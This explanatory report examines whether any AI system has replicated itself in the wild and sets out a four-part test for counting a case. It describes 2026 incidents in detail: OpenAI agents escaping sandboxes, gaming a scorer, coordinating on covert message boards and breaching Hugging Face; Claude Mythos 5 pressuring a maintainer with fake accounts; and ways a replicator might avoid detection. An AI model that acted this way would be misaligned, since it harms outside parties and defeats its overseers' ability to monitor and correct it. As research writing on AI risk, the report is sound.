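# Autonomous replication by AI systems: why no case in the wild has been documented, and how that could change abruptly

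## What would count as an AI system replicating in the wild?

Autonomous replication occurs when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer, without human help, and the copy can do the same again. Researchers have made AI systems do this in laboratories. AI systems have also escaped confinement, which is not the same as replicating. In July 2026, hundreds of them at OpenAI worked together to escape the software containers that held them, as Croxton reported in *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026). But nobody has yet documented an AI system copying itself from machine to machine in the wild, meaning outside any experiment, on computers whose owners have not agreed to take part. The significance of this absence depends partly on how replication is defined, because several things that resemble it lack an essential part.

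### What there is to copy

A large language model, the kind of AI system at issue here, is essentially a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. During this process, called inference, a computer uses the weights to continue a given text one fragment at a time.

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two work together, using the word "scaffolding" for the harness. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes which action to take next, and the harness carries it out, for instance by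 running a command on a computer, then adds the result to the text the model receives at the next step. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal.

An agent that copies itself must move more than its weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) list the weights, the harness and the prompt, which is the written instruction that sets the agent's goal. Weights alone on a disk do nothing. With inference software, they can answer questions but don't yet act on their own.

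Whether an agent can copy itself also depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet without holding the file. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. An agent built on an open-weight model may well run on the same machine as its weights, and can then copy them like any other file. With a hosted model, the harness may run on a user's laptop while the weights stay in a data centre that the agent cannot access. Because the Claude and GPT agents that Air and colleagues tested on replication could not move their own weights, the researchers gave them the weights of a Qwen model to copy.

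### Copying a model is a physical task

The size of a model's file is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so the file is 432 gigabits and takes about 7 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. At four bits per parameter, the same model takes up 13.5 GB.

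Real files differ somewhat in size from the formula's estimate. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. At four bits per parameter, the formula gives 500 MB, but the file was 768 MB because such files usually keep some of their numbers at higher precision. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied, a Qwen with 122 billion parameters, took up about 119 GB, or nearly one byte per parameter.

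| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 20 megabits a second (a slow home upload) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 0.77 GB | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122 billion parameters, about 1 byte each | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |

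The receiving machine needs enough disk space for the file and enough memory to hold the weights while the model runs. The 54 GB model fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, and the 119 GB model needs two. After the transfer, something must install the inference software, start it and check that it responds. The whole replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Air and colleagues.

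Ordinary malware can be smaller than a photograph. Watkins, one of the experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argued that copying a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network". The experts also expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This is a good point about the largest models, but a much weaker one about a 13.5 GB file, which is about as big as a few films.

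### History: the idea in 2023

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept of autonomous replication to July 2023, when the non-profit METR, then also known as ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) as a danger that laboratories should test for. In that work, Kinniment and colleagues called an AI system capable of ARA to the extent that it could make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy was failing and switch to another. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks chosen to be easier than ARA, such as setting up a small open-weight model on a rented server. The agents managed only the easiest. Kinniment and colleagues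 judged them far from capable of ARA, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. Anthropic's later version, according to Pan and colleagues, put more weight on offensive abilities, such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving humans, and on whether the model could survive on its own if no human stepped in to stop it. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided the capability into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights (moving them out of the systems of the organisation that holds them), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there.

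Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an awkward standard for judging a real event because it requires a system to earn money as well as replicate. A program that spread across hijacked computers without earning or spending money would be replicating, but it would not meet the standard for ARA.

### A four-part test

A narrower test serves better. An AI system has replicated in the wild if all of the following hold:

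1. The copy runs on a computer outside any experiment, whose owner has not agreed to take part.
2. No human performs or directs the steps.
3. The copy works without the original.
4. The copy can copy itself again.

The condition about the computer depends on consent, not distance. Air and colleagues once let an agent copy itself along a chain of virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers had set up every machine themselves for the experiment, so this was a laboratory result.

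A human can start the process, as long as no human directs it afterwards. A single prompt launched that same chain, but the prompt contained no attack code or information about the later targets, and nobody intervened afterwards, so the agent did the replicating. If someone had picked each target or repaired the installation whenever it stalled, the agent would have been that person's tool. There will be intermediate cases, such as an operator who checks in once a week, and for those it makes sense to ask how far the copies got between checks.

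A copy is independent of the original if it would keep running after someone switched off the first machine. Its weights need not have come from that machine. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, consider an AI worm, which is self-spreading malware that uses an AI model to decide how to attack each new machine. They note that the worm could either carry its weights with it or download them again from a public repository, and then run inference on the hijacked hardware. Either method would produce an independent copy. In experiments by Air and colleagues, some agents chose to download the weights without being told to. A repository can prevent further downloads by withdrawing the file, but a copy that already has the weights on its disk could still pass them on directly.

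A copy's ability to copy itself again is the easiest condition to overlook, and it distinguishes a growing population from a single unauthorised installation. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests, and measured separately whether a copy could go on to attack the next machine. Their headline success rates therefore don't directly measure whether copies can replicate. Britain's AI Security Institute includes this condition in its "Recursive Replication" task, in which an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network and the copies then face the same task. In a real incident, the best proof of this ability would be a copy made by another copy.

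### Who starts it

It would count as replication in the wild if a human deliberately released a self-replicating AI system, or if an AI system started copying itself without being asked. Air and colleagues rightly treat these as separate threats, because they depend on different properties of the model and different conditions in the world.

When a human releases the replicator, the prompt supplies the goal, so the model needs only the ability to replicate. Open-weight models can be downloaded, so the person doesn't have to steal one. Air and colleagues see motives for both criminals and state-aligned groups, including espionage, evading sanctions and keeping access to networks that defenders are trying to clean.

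An AI system that starts replicating on its own must be inclined to do so as well as able to. If it runs on a hosted model, it must also exfiltrate its weights or somehow recreate them, then find hardware powerful enough to run them, which may be scarce for the most capable models. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights, so replication is easier for it even when no person starts the process. After several generations of copies, it may be hard to tell from outside whether a person or the AI system started the replication. If a person released the first copy, they may be no more able than anyone else to recall the rest.

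### Hard cases

Agents routinely start other agents. Even in 2023, some agents that Kinniment and colleagues built could delegate parts of a task to new sub-agents. When an agent on a hosted model does this, the provider's servers handle more requests to the same weights. The model stays on the provider's machines, and the provider can stop every agent. Unauthorised copies on a company's own servers come closer to replication in the wild. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR has concluded that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside the companies that build them. That is a finding about what models could do. If a model did this and the deployment started others, that might be real copying, but one organisation would still own every machine involved. It is better to call this a rogue deployment and reserve "in the wild" for copies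 that have reached other people's computers.

An ordinary computer worm, as Zhou and Freeman define it, copies itself from one machine to the next without human input. It does so on strangers' computers, and each copy works alone and can spread again. Worms therefore meet all four conditions, but they do not count because the copies contain no AI system. This makes a practical difference, according to Zhou and Freeman, because malware containing a model could work out how to deal with an unfamiliar device, while a conventional worm has only the methods its author wrote into it.

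A prompt can also spread by itself. The best-known example is Morris II (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), a piece of text that induces an AI email assistant to pass the same text on to other assistants. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor built for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. On an isolated test network, it travelled through as many as five agents in a row, and the chains weakened mainly because the models garbled the text when passing it on. Such prompt worms can do damage without access to any model's weights. They are not AI replication, because they copy a message and not the weights, and every model that handles the message was already installed and running before it arrived.

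Another case is malware that queries a hosted model. The program on each infected machine may spread freely, sending a description of its surroundings to the model and acting on the reply. But the weights stay with the provider, and if the provider closes the account, every copy loses the model at once. Copies with stolen access to several providers would be harder to shut down, and an agent's harness, prompt and stored memory are arguably as much a part of it as the weights are. Even so, these copies depend on a service that somebody else can withdraw, and replication is worrying mostly because it could make an AI system independent of any such service.

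The experiments with Claude and GPT also raise the possibility that an agent running on a hosted model could install an open-weight model on a new machine. The installed model would be a different system, perhaps a weaker one. In the wild, the original agent would have released a replicator, but replication itself would begin only when the open-weight model set up another copy of itself.

Stolen weights run by a thief do not count as autonomous replication, because the thief installs the model, but theft could still lead to it. Kinniment and colleagues left exfiltration out of their definition of ARA so that it would also cover models whose weights had leaked, and they noted that malicious people could train such a model further to bring out its abilities. A thief who then gave the model a harness and an instruction to spread, and left it alone, would have released a replicator.

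### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

News reports in 2026 often called all of this "rogue AI". In October of that year, Oliver Sourbut, who worked on RepliBench, published *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, which distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals have done for decades. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the agent. Sourbut's running example is an attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of AI models. Sourbut writes that break-ins and breakouts have both happened, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

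Neither a break-in nor a breakout requires any copying. An agent running on a hosted model can leave its test environment and enter another company's network without its weights moving. It can run commands on that company's servers, but inference still happens in the provider's data centre, where the provider can stop it. Insider infiltration, in the ordinary sense of the term, would not need a second copy either, only a trusted position inside an organisation. Full escape comes nearest to replication. An agent that moved its own weights to an outside machine, got them running there beyond its developer's reach and could repeat the process would meet all four conditions.

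## Has any AI system done this so far?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known case meets all four conditions. AI agents have escaped test environments meant to contain them and attacked outside systems without human direction, but nobody has reported that they also copied out their weights. Criminals have built malware that uses AI models, and some of it spreads from machine to machine, but it is controlled by people or depends on models that run elsewhere.

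Zhou and Freeman, who study autonomous replication at Anthropic, still described it as a future threat on 12 October 2026. They thought that small replicators carrying their own weights might become possible soon after the end of the year. They could have missed a case, and some of the incidents below came close enough to need a careful look.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious breakout so far happened at OpenAI in July 2026. It started in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct access to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could really do. The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store, a third-party product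 called Artifactory, and nearly everything that followed went through this store.

Agents had been misusing the store since the spring, during training runs. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. By 26 May, some agents were using a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. Others reached the internet through a web cache that OpenAI had provided, found six Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web, and used them to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their traffic knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

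The agents were back on the internet within a day. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, learned from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded it couldn't solve its task legitimately set up a new message board in the store. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and about 1,200 used it between 7 and 13 July, each from its own sandbox. They were mostly trying to cheat. Within four hours they had worked out how to produce ExploitGym's answers without solving the tasks, and they then spent days trying to make this look honest to the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this project, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, they most often said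 they were doing so to learn how the scorer worked.

An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. GPT-5.6 models were available to customers at the time, but the version in the tests ran with fewer safeguards.

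On 9 July, agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a relay. The same day, they began storing data and attack code in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could get them. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a data file that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their secrets, and by that afternoon agents were running commands on those servers. They went from a single container to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data.

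OpenAI calls this "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

### What the agents left on other people's machines

Whether any of this was replication depends on what the agents put on outside computers, which OpenAI's report describes in detail. In May, they installed a relay program on Hugging Face and used it to install a second. In July, they turned the Modal customer's container into a relay and launch pad, and later connected it to Hugging Face's private network. They stored credentials, attack code and software images in the stranger's storage account. They installed a control script on Hugging Face's workers and started new containers of their own in two clusters. They also stored stolen data in public Hugging Face datasets, including an encrypted archive in five pieces.

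This list does not include a model. OpenAI reports no weights, inference software or running agent on any outside machine. The report mentions an agent "executing code inside" the Modal container, but almost certainly only the commands ran there, while the model that chose them ran at OpenAI and sent them out through the store.

These footholds depended on the agents for instructions. Every five seconds, the control script checked a public dataset for new commands, ran any it found and uploaded the results. It couldn't make decisions, so if the agents had stopped writing commands, it would have kept checking the dataset and finding nothing new to run until somebody deleted it.

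OpenAI never explicitly says that no weights left its systems, so that conclusion rests on indirect evidence, some of it fairly strong. By 23 July, the company had locked down the weights and shut down the workloads it knew of that used the research model's family. It found one more version, with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. These steps would not have stopped a copy running elsewhere, yet the report's timeline contains no agent activity after responders began stopping the test runs on 19 July. The likely size of the weights also makes a hidden transfer less likely. The report gives sizes for two of the archives that the agents moved, 16 MB and 731 MB. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the research model, but the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weights of a leading model probably run to hundreds of gigabytes.

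However, no outsider has publicly confirmed this point. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood Research looked only at how the agents behaved and reasoned. Greenblatt makes clear that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

The agents probably came nearest to exfiltration inside OpenAI. On 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack was over, agents built on another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control. That day they went on to gain control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 entries in the company's store of passwords and keys. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the test infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI doesn't report that they reached any weights or looked for them, but an agent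 with that much control of its developer's systems is far better placed to find weights than one in a sandbox.

In an episode that looked more like copying, starting on 9 July, an agent got the store to save the agent's own software image under a trusted image's name, so that a test machine requesting the trusted image would run the agent's instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Even if one had, the attack would have spread the agent's code without copying the model.

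So the incident clearly meets only the condition that no human performs or directs the steps. It meets half of another condition, because the agents' programs ran on computers whose owners had not agreed to take part, but those programs were not copies of an AI system. Later agents did inherit notes and files from earlier ones. The agent that founded the July message board handed its work to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the agents of 19 July picked up keys from their predecessors. But the agents themselves came from OpenAI's own test runs.

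### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had a breakout in the same month. It was testing models on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards.

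On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute's security team saw data leaving the test system through an anonymity network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

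UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

If the maintainer had given in, the malicious code could have ended up running on the computers of people who installed the software, none of whom had agreed to be in a test. That would have been a serious attack but not replication, because Mythos 5 itself would have stayed on the servers where it was already running.

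The case is stronger evidence of autonomy than it first looks. No human chose the maintainer as a target, and the institute had not asked for an attack on anybody outside the simulated network. A belief that the whole world was part of the exercise probably doesn't fully explain what the agent did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

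### Websites, portals and improvised message boards

The remaining breakouts were smaller. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one July case, which Fortune also covered, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

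In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

These incidents are worrying because they involved break-ins or misuse of other people's websites. They provide little evidence about replication, because neither company has reported that an agent exfiltrated its weights in any of them.

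Agents have also used public websites to pass messages. During the Hugging Face attack, they sent commands and collected results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and passed some results through public text-sharing sites. This behavior seems to have started earlier. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had in rare cases learned to leave each other messages in shared places even when the official collaboration tool was off. In an example OpenAI calls hypothetical but typical, an agent writes answers to test questions, and a request for another answer, into a web address on a shared page.

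A message like that can outlast the agent that wrote it, and an agent that starts days later can read it and continue the work. Such a message resembles the prompt worms of the previous section in this respect and fails the test for the same reason.

### Malware that asks a model what to do

Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control) have run on strangers' machines for decades. An AI model that did the same would be new.

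CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, goes furthest in replacing the human operator. Cisco's security research group, Talos, described it on 22 September 2026. Malware of this kind usually waits for orders from a server that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four hosted models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Each model picks the next action from a short menu, and the program carries out the action with the most votes. DeepSeek's choice breaks ties. If no model gives a usable answer, the program sleeps and tries again.

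Nobody has confirmed that CLOSEDQUORUM ever ran on a victim's computer. Fetterman connected its developer to criminal forum posts dating back to 2025, but the version circulating publicly had placeholders instead of passwords for the AI services. Talos therefore worked out the voting system by reading the program and never watched a complete run.

It doesn't spread either, at least in the version that Talos analysed. One of the actions it can choose is named "move", which sounds like moving to another machine, but Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that no code implemented it. Nothing would have happened if the models had voted for it. Paganini (2026), in *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next*, says that the program needs no human operator. This is true of the decisions it makes after installation, but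 somebody or something else has to install it on each machine.

CLOSEDQUORUM does not contain a model. The whole program is 16.4 MB, about a fiftieth of the size of the small model that Saxton ran on a home computer. It therefore works only as long as at least one of four companies answers its requests, and Fetterman lists refusals and usage limits among its weaknesses. All four companies also publish open-weight models, so a criminal could in principle bundle one with the malware.

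PROMPTFLUX, by contrast, tries to spread but does much less decision-making. Google's threat intelligence group described it in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). The program asks Gemini to rewrite its code so antivirus software will have more trouble recognising it, and it tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google judged it experimental and found no sign that it could yet compromise a victim's device or network. Even a successful version would have spread only a small script that relied on Gemini.

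Later programs use models for narrower jobs. According to *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026), the botnet x47.c uses xAI's model Grok to choose among predefined actions that help it stay on an infected machine. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports that Talos has seen in the wild an AI-integrated framework for controlling infected machines. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, which steals passwords and wallets, then uses language models to profile the victims and rank their most valuable assets. VOLTA also deletes itself rather than replicating.

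In early July 2026, the Chinese security laboratory XLab noticed a botnet, NadMesh, that was spreading across the internet unattended. It targets AI services in particular, works through more than 90 built-in ranges of cloud addresses, and has over 20 ways of breaking in. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* calls it autonomous, but the features XLab lists are those of a conventional worm, and there is no indication that an AI system directs it.

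### CARBONATO

The malware that comes closest to passing the test is CARBONATO, which came to light in September 2026. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that breaks into servers through exposed controls for Docker, a program for running software in containers, and spreads to other machines it can reach. It installs an AI agent on the captured machines. The operators send instructions over the messaging service Telegram, and the agent turns them into commands, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026).

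This malware is in circulation, spreads, and carries an agent with it, so in those respects it is ahead of CLOSEDQUORUM and PROMPTFLUX. It fails the condition about human direction because people tell the agent what to do. ThreatDown also describes the agent as a tool for use after a break-in, which suggests that ordinary code does the spreading and the AI plays little part.

Whether a copy would work independently depends on where the model runs, and the evidence on that is thinner. Security Affairs, the news site that published Paganini's article, also ran a headline saying that CARBONATO steals credentials to fund its own gateway to language models. A botnet that carried its own model weights would have little use for such credentials. Most likely, CARBONATO copies every part of an agent except the weights, and the harness on each captured server sends queries to models on someone else's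 hardware.

CARBONATO would meet all four conditions if its operators put an open-weight model on captured servers powerful enough to run it, and let the agent choose its own targets and install the next copy. These changes would be fairly small, but nobody has reported a version with them.

### People who attack with AI

In many other intrusions, AI agents do much of the work for a human attacker. A financially motivated criminal used a system of several agents to obtain thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Stealing credentials does not require making another copy of the AI system.

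The security company Trend Micro reconstructed how another attacker ran a small botnet by talking to an AI assistant. At 12:42, the attacker told the assistant to look into moving the botnet's control server, and six minutes later the new server was running. When the attacker returned from a break at 14:20, none of the hijacked machines had reconnected. The assistant eventually found that traffic was going to both the old and new servers, and told the attacker to shut down the old one. The attacker did so at 15:22, and the machines reconnected.

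An AI system set up a working server on a new computer in minutes, which is a good part of what replication requires. But it moved the attacker's software rather than itself, did so on request, and needed a person to switch off the old server. Section 1 allows for operators who check in only occasionally, but this operator was available for most of the afternoon.

Intrusions that use open-weight models matter more for replication because nobody has to steal the weights. According to Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, a group called CyberCartel used Grok, Claude and Kimi in attacks on Latin American banks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes Kimi's weights, so the group could have run the model on its own hardware, but it could just as easily have paid for a hosted version.

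A program can use an open-weight model without holding a copy of it. Google's November 2025 report describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program that hackers working for the Russian state used against targets in Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands, but it contacted the model over the internet through a service hosted by Hugging Face. The victims' machines never held the weights, so the model could not have spread from one machine to the next.

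### The cases against the test

The four conditions describe a copy, but most of these cases don't involve one. The table therefore applies the condition about other people's computers loosely, counting any program that the agent or the malware's operator installed on them.

| Case | Ran on computers whose owners had not agreed | No human directed the steps | Works without the original | Can copy itself again |
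|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, but only scripts, relays and containers | Yes | No, the models ran at OpenAI | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK AISI test, July 2026 | No, the project did not accept the code | Yes | No copy reported | No copy reported |
| Claude on real websites, reported October 2026 | None reported | Yes | No copy reported | No copy reported |
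| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, June 2026 | None reported | Apparently | No copy reported | No copy reported |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | No confirmed victims | Yes, by design | No, it needs hosted models | No |
| PROMPTFLUX | No confirmed victims | Untested | No, it needs Gemini | It tries to, but copies only a script |
| CARBONATO | Yes | No, operators send instructions | Probably not | The botnet spreads, apparently without a model |

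The cases most often fail the condition that the copy must work without the original. None clearly meets it, and only CARBONATO leaves much room for doubt. This is nearly always because the model was hosted and its weights never reached the machine where its commands ran. Almost as many cases fail the condition that the copy must be able to copy itself again, while most of the cases in the table meet the condition about human direction.

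## If it had happened, would anyone know?

The lack of a documented case could mean that no AI system has replicated in the wild, or that one has and nobody has reported it. The more likely it is that a real case would have become public by now, the stronger the evidence that none has occurred. For that to happen, somebody would have had to notice the replicator, recognise it as an AI system copying itself rather than ordinary malware, and report it publicly. In the incidents of 2026, people often noticed something odd early but took much longer to recognise what it was and tell anyone.

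### Who could see a replicator

| Who | What they might notice | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Large transfers out of their own systems, strange commands in their agents' transcripts | Copies running on other people's hardware |
| Cloud providers | Rented machines suddenly working at full load, complaints about attacks coming from them | A model on a machine where AI work is normal |
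| Security firms | Break-ins and unfamiliar programs on machines they monitor | Machines that nobody pays them to monitor |
| Model-sharing sites | Many downloads of the same weights from unrelated addresses | A few extra downloads of a popular model |
| Owners of infected machines | A slow computer, a full disk, a higher bill | The cause |

A hosted model that exfiltrated its weights would probably leave traces at the company that trained it, but an open-weight model would not. Detection would then fall to everyone else in the table, and none of them would see the whole process. A cloud provider might see only a busy processor, and a security firm might see only a break-in. To prove that a copy had made another copy, an investigator would need records from several machines, possibly with different owners in different countries.

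### The noise a large model makes

*‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026), a Guardian article about the experiments by Air and colleagues, quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who argued that a replicator would be hard to hide. He said that sending 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He also thought the test machines were much easier targets than a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

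An AI replicator could also be detected after the transfer. Its model fills memory and keeps a processor busy for as long as it runs, and each new break-in could trip an alarm. Ordinary malware can sit idle for months, but an AI replicator has to run its model whenever it needs to decide something.

The attack on Hugging Face supports O'Reilly's view, at least for well-defended targets. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Neither it nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies worked out on 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's, partly because credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken.

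In May, O'Reilly said that nobody had done this in the wild with a locally run model "as far as I know". He also said that what Air and colleagues documented had been technically possible for months. So a skilled person could have released a replicator before most defenders had any reason to look for one.

### Quieter replicators

O'Reilly was describing a large model moving through a monitored company network. A smaller model would be much harder to notice. A quantised model, one stored at lower precision, could pass for a large game download. But quantising also reduces a model's quality, so the replicators that are easiest to hide might also be the worst at breaking into new machines.

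A replicator could also avoid suspicious transfers of its weights between infected machines by having each copy download them from a public site, as some agents chose to do in the experiments by Air and colleagues. A monitoring team would then see a download from a site that software developers use every day. This might still look odd at a bank branch, but it would look normal at a company that works with AI.

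Home computers have no monitoring team. Many lack the memory for a useful model, but a good gaming PC can run a small one. If an AI system copied itself onto one, the owner might hear the fan, find the machine slow and reinstall the operating system. That would remove the copy and most of the evidence, and nobody would learn that an AI system had been there.

Organisations that do find an intruder have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. Even where the law requires them to report, they may be slow. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency that runs Medicare in Australia. Of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning of them.

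### How long disclosure took in 2026

| Incident | Began | Came to light | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it | 5 days |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the agency | 83 days |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 24 May | 4 September, when outside researchers published a report | 103 days |
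| An early Claude Opus 4.6 in a test | January | August, when Anthropic found it | About 7 months |

OpenAI's staff came across the agents' internal message boards several times before they understood them. Around 26 May, two weeks after the first note, an internal team saw agents using a board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had crashed the store. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the significance of the messages. The company began shutting the tests down only after another alert on 19 July, nearly eight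 weeks after the internal team saw agents using a board.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts how agents doing web research tasks began leaving links on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers. A human moderator was the first to notice the links and, understandably mistaking them for spam, removed them on 2 June. The agents went on to make about 13,000 edits in one week that month. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognised them as AI agents until late August, when researchers working with the non-profit Nightingale went looking for agents on the open web.

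Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people familiar with the matter who said that company officials had by then known of the episode for weeks and kept it quiet. Others told the reporters that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. According to SiliconANGLE, the company later said that it regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases.

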